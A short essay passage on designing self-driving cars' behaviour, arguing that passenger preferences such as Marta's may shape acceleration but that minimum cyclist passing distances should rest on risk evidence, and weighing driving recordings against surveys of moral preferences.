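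Recordings are also a reasonable starting point for making Marta comfortable, as long as feedback can correct them. But the limits have to protect people outside the car as well as the passenger. Marta can have almost entire control over how briskly the car accelerates on an empty road, but not over how close it passes to a cyclist, because a distance that feels comfortable to her through a closed window may terrify him. Engineers therefore need to base the minimum passing distance on evidence about risk and how cyclists experience being passed, and apply her preferences only above that minimum.

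Observed driving can't replace asking people about their moral preferences. It leaves out most of the choices in question and most of the people at risk, and it doesn't show whether a driver is acting on principle or out of bad habit. Surveys can't settle what is right either, but researchers can use them to include pedestrians, present rare cases to everyone and ask for reasons. If Marta tells researchers that cars should leave cyclists two metres but her recordings show that she leaves one, the one metre should not count as her considered view. She may have misjudged the distance, been in a hurry, or never thought about it until somebody asked.
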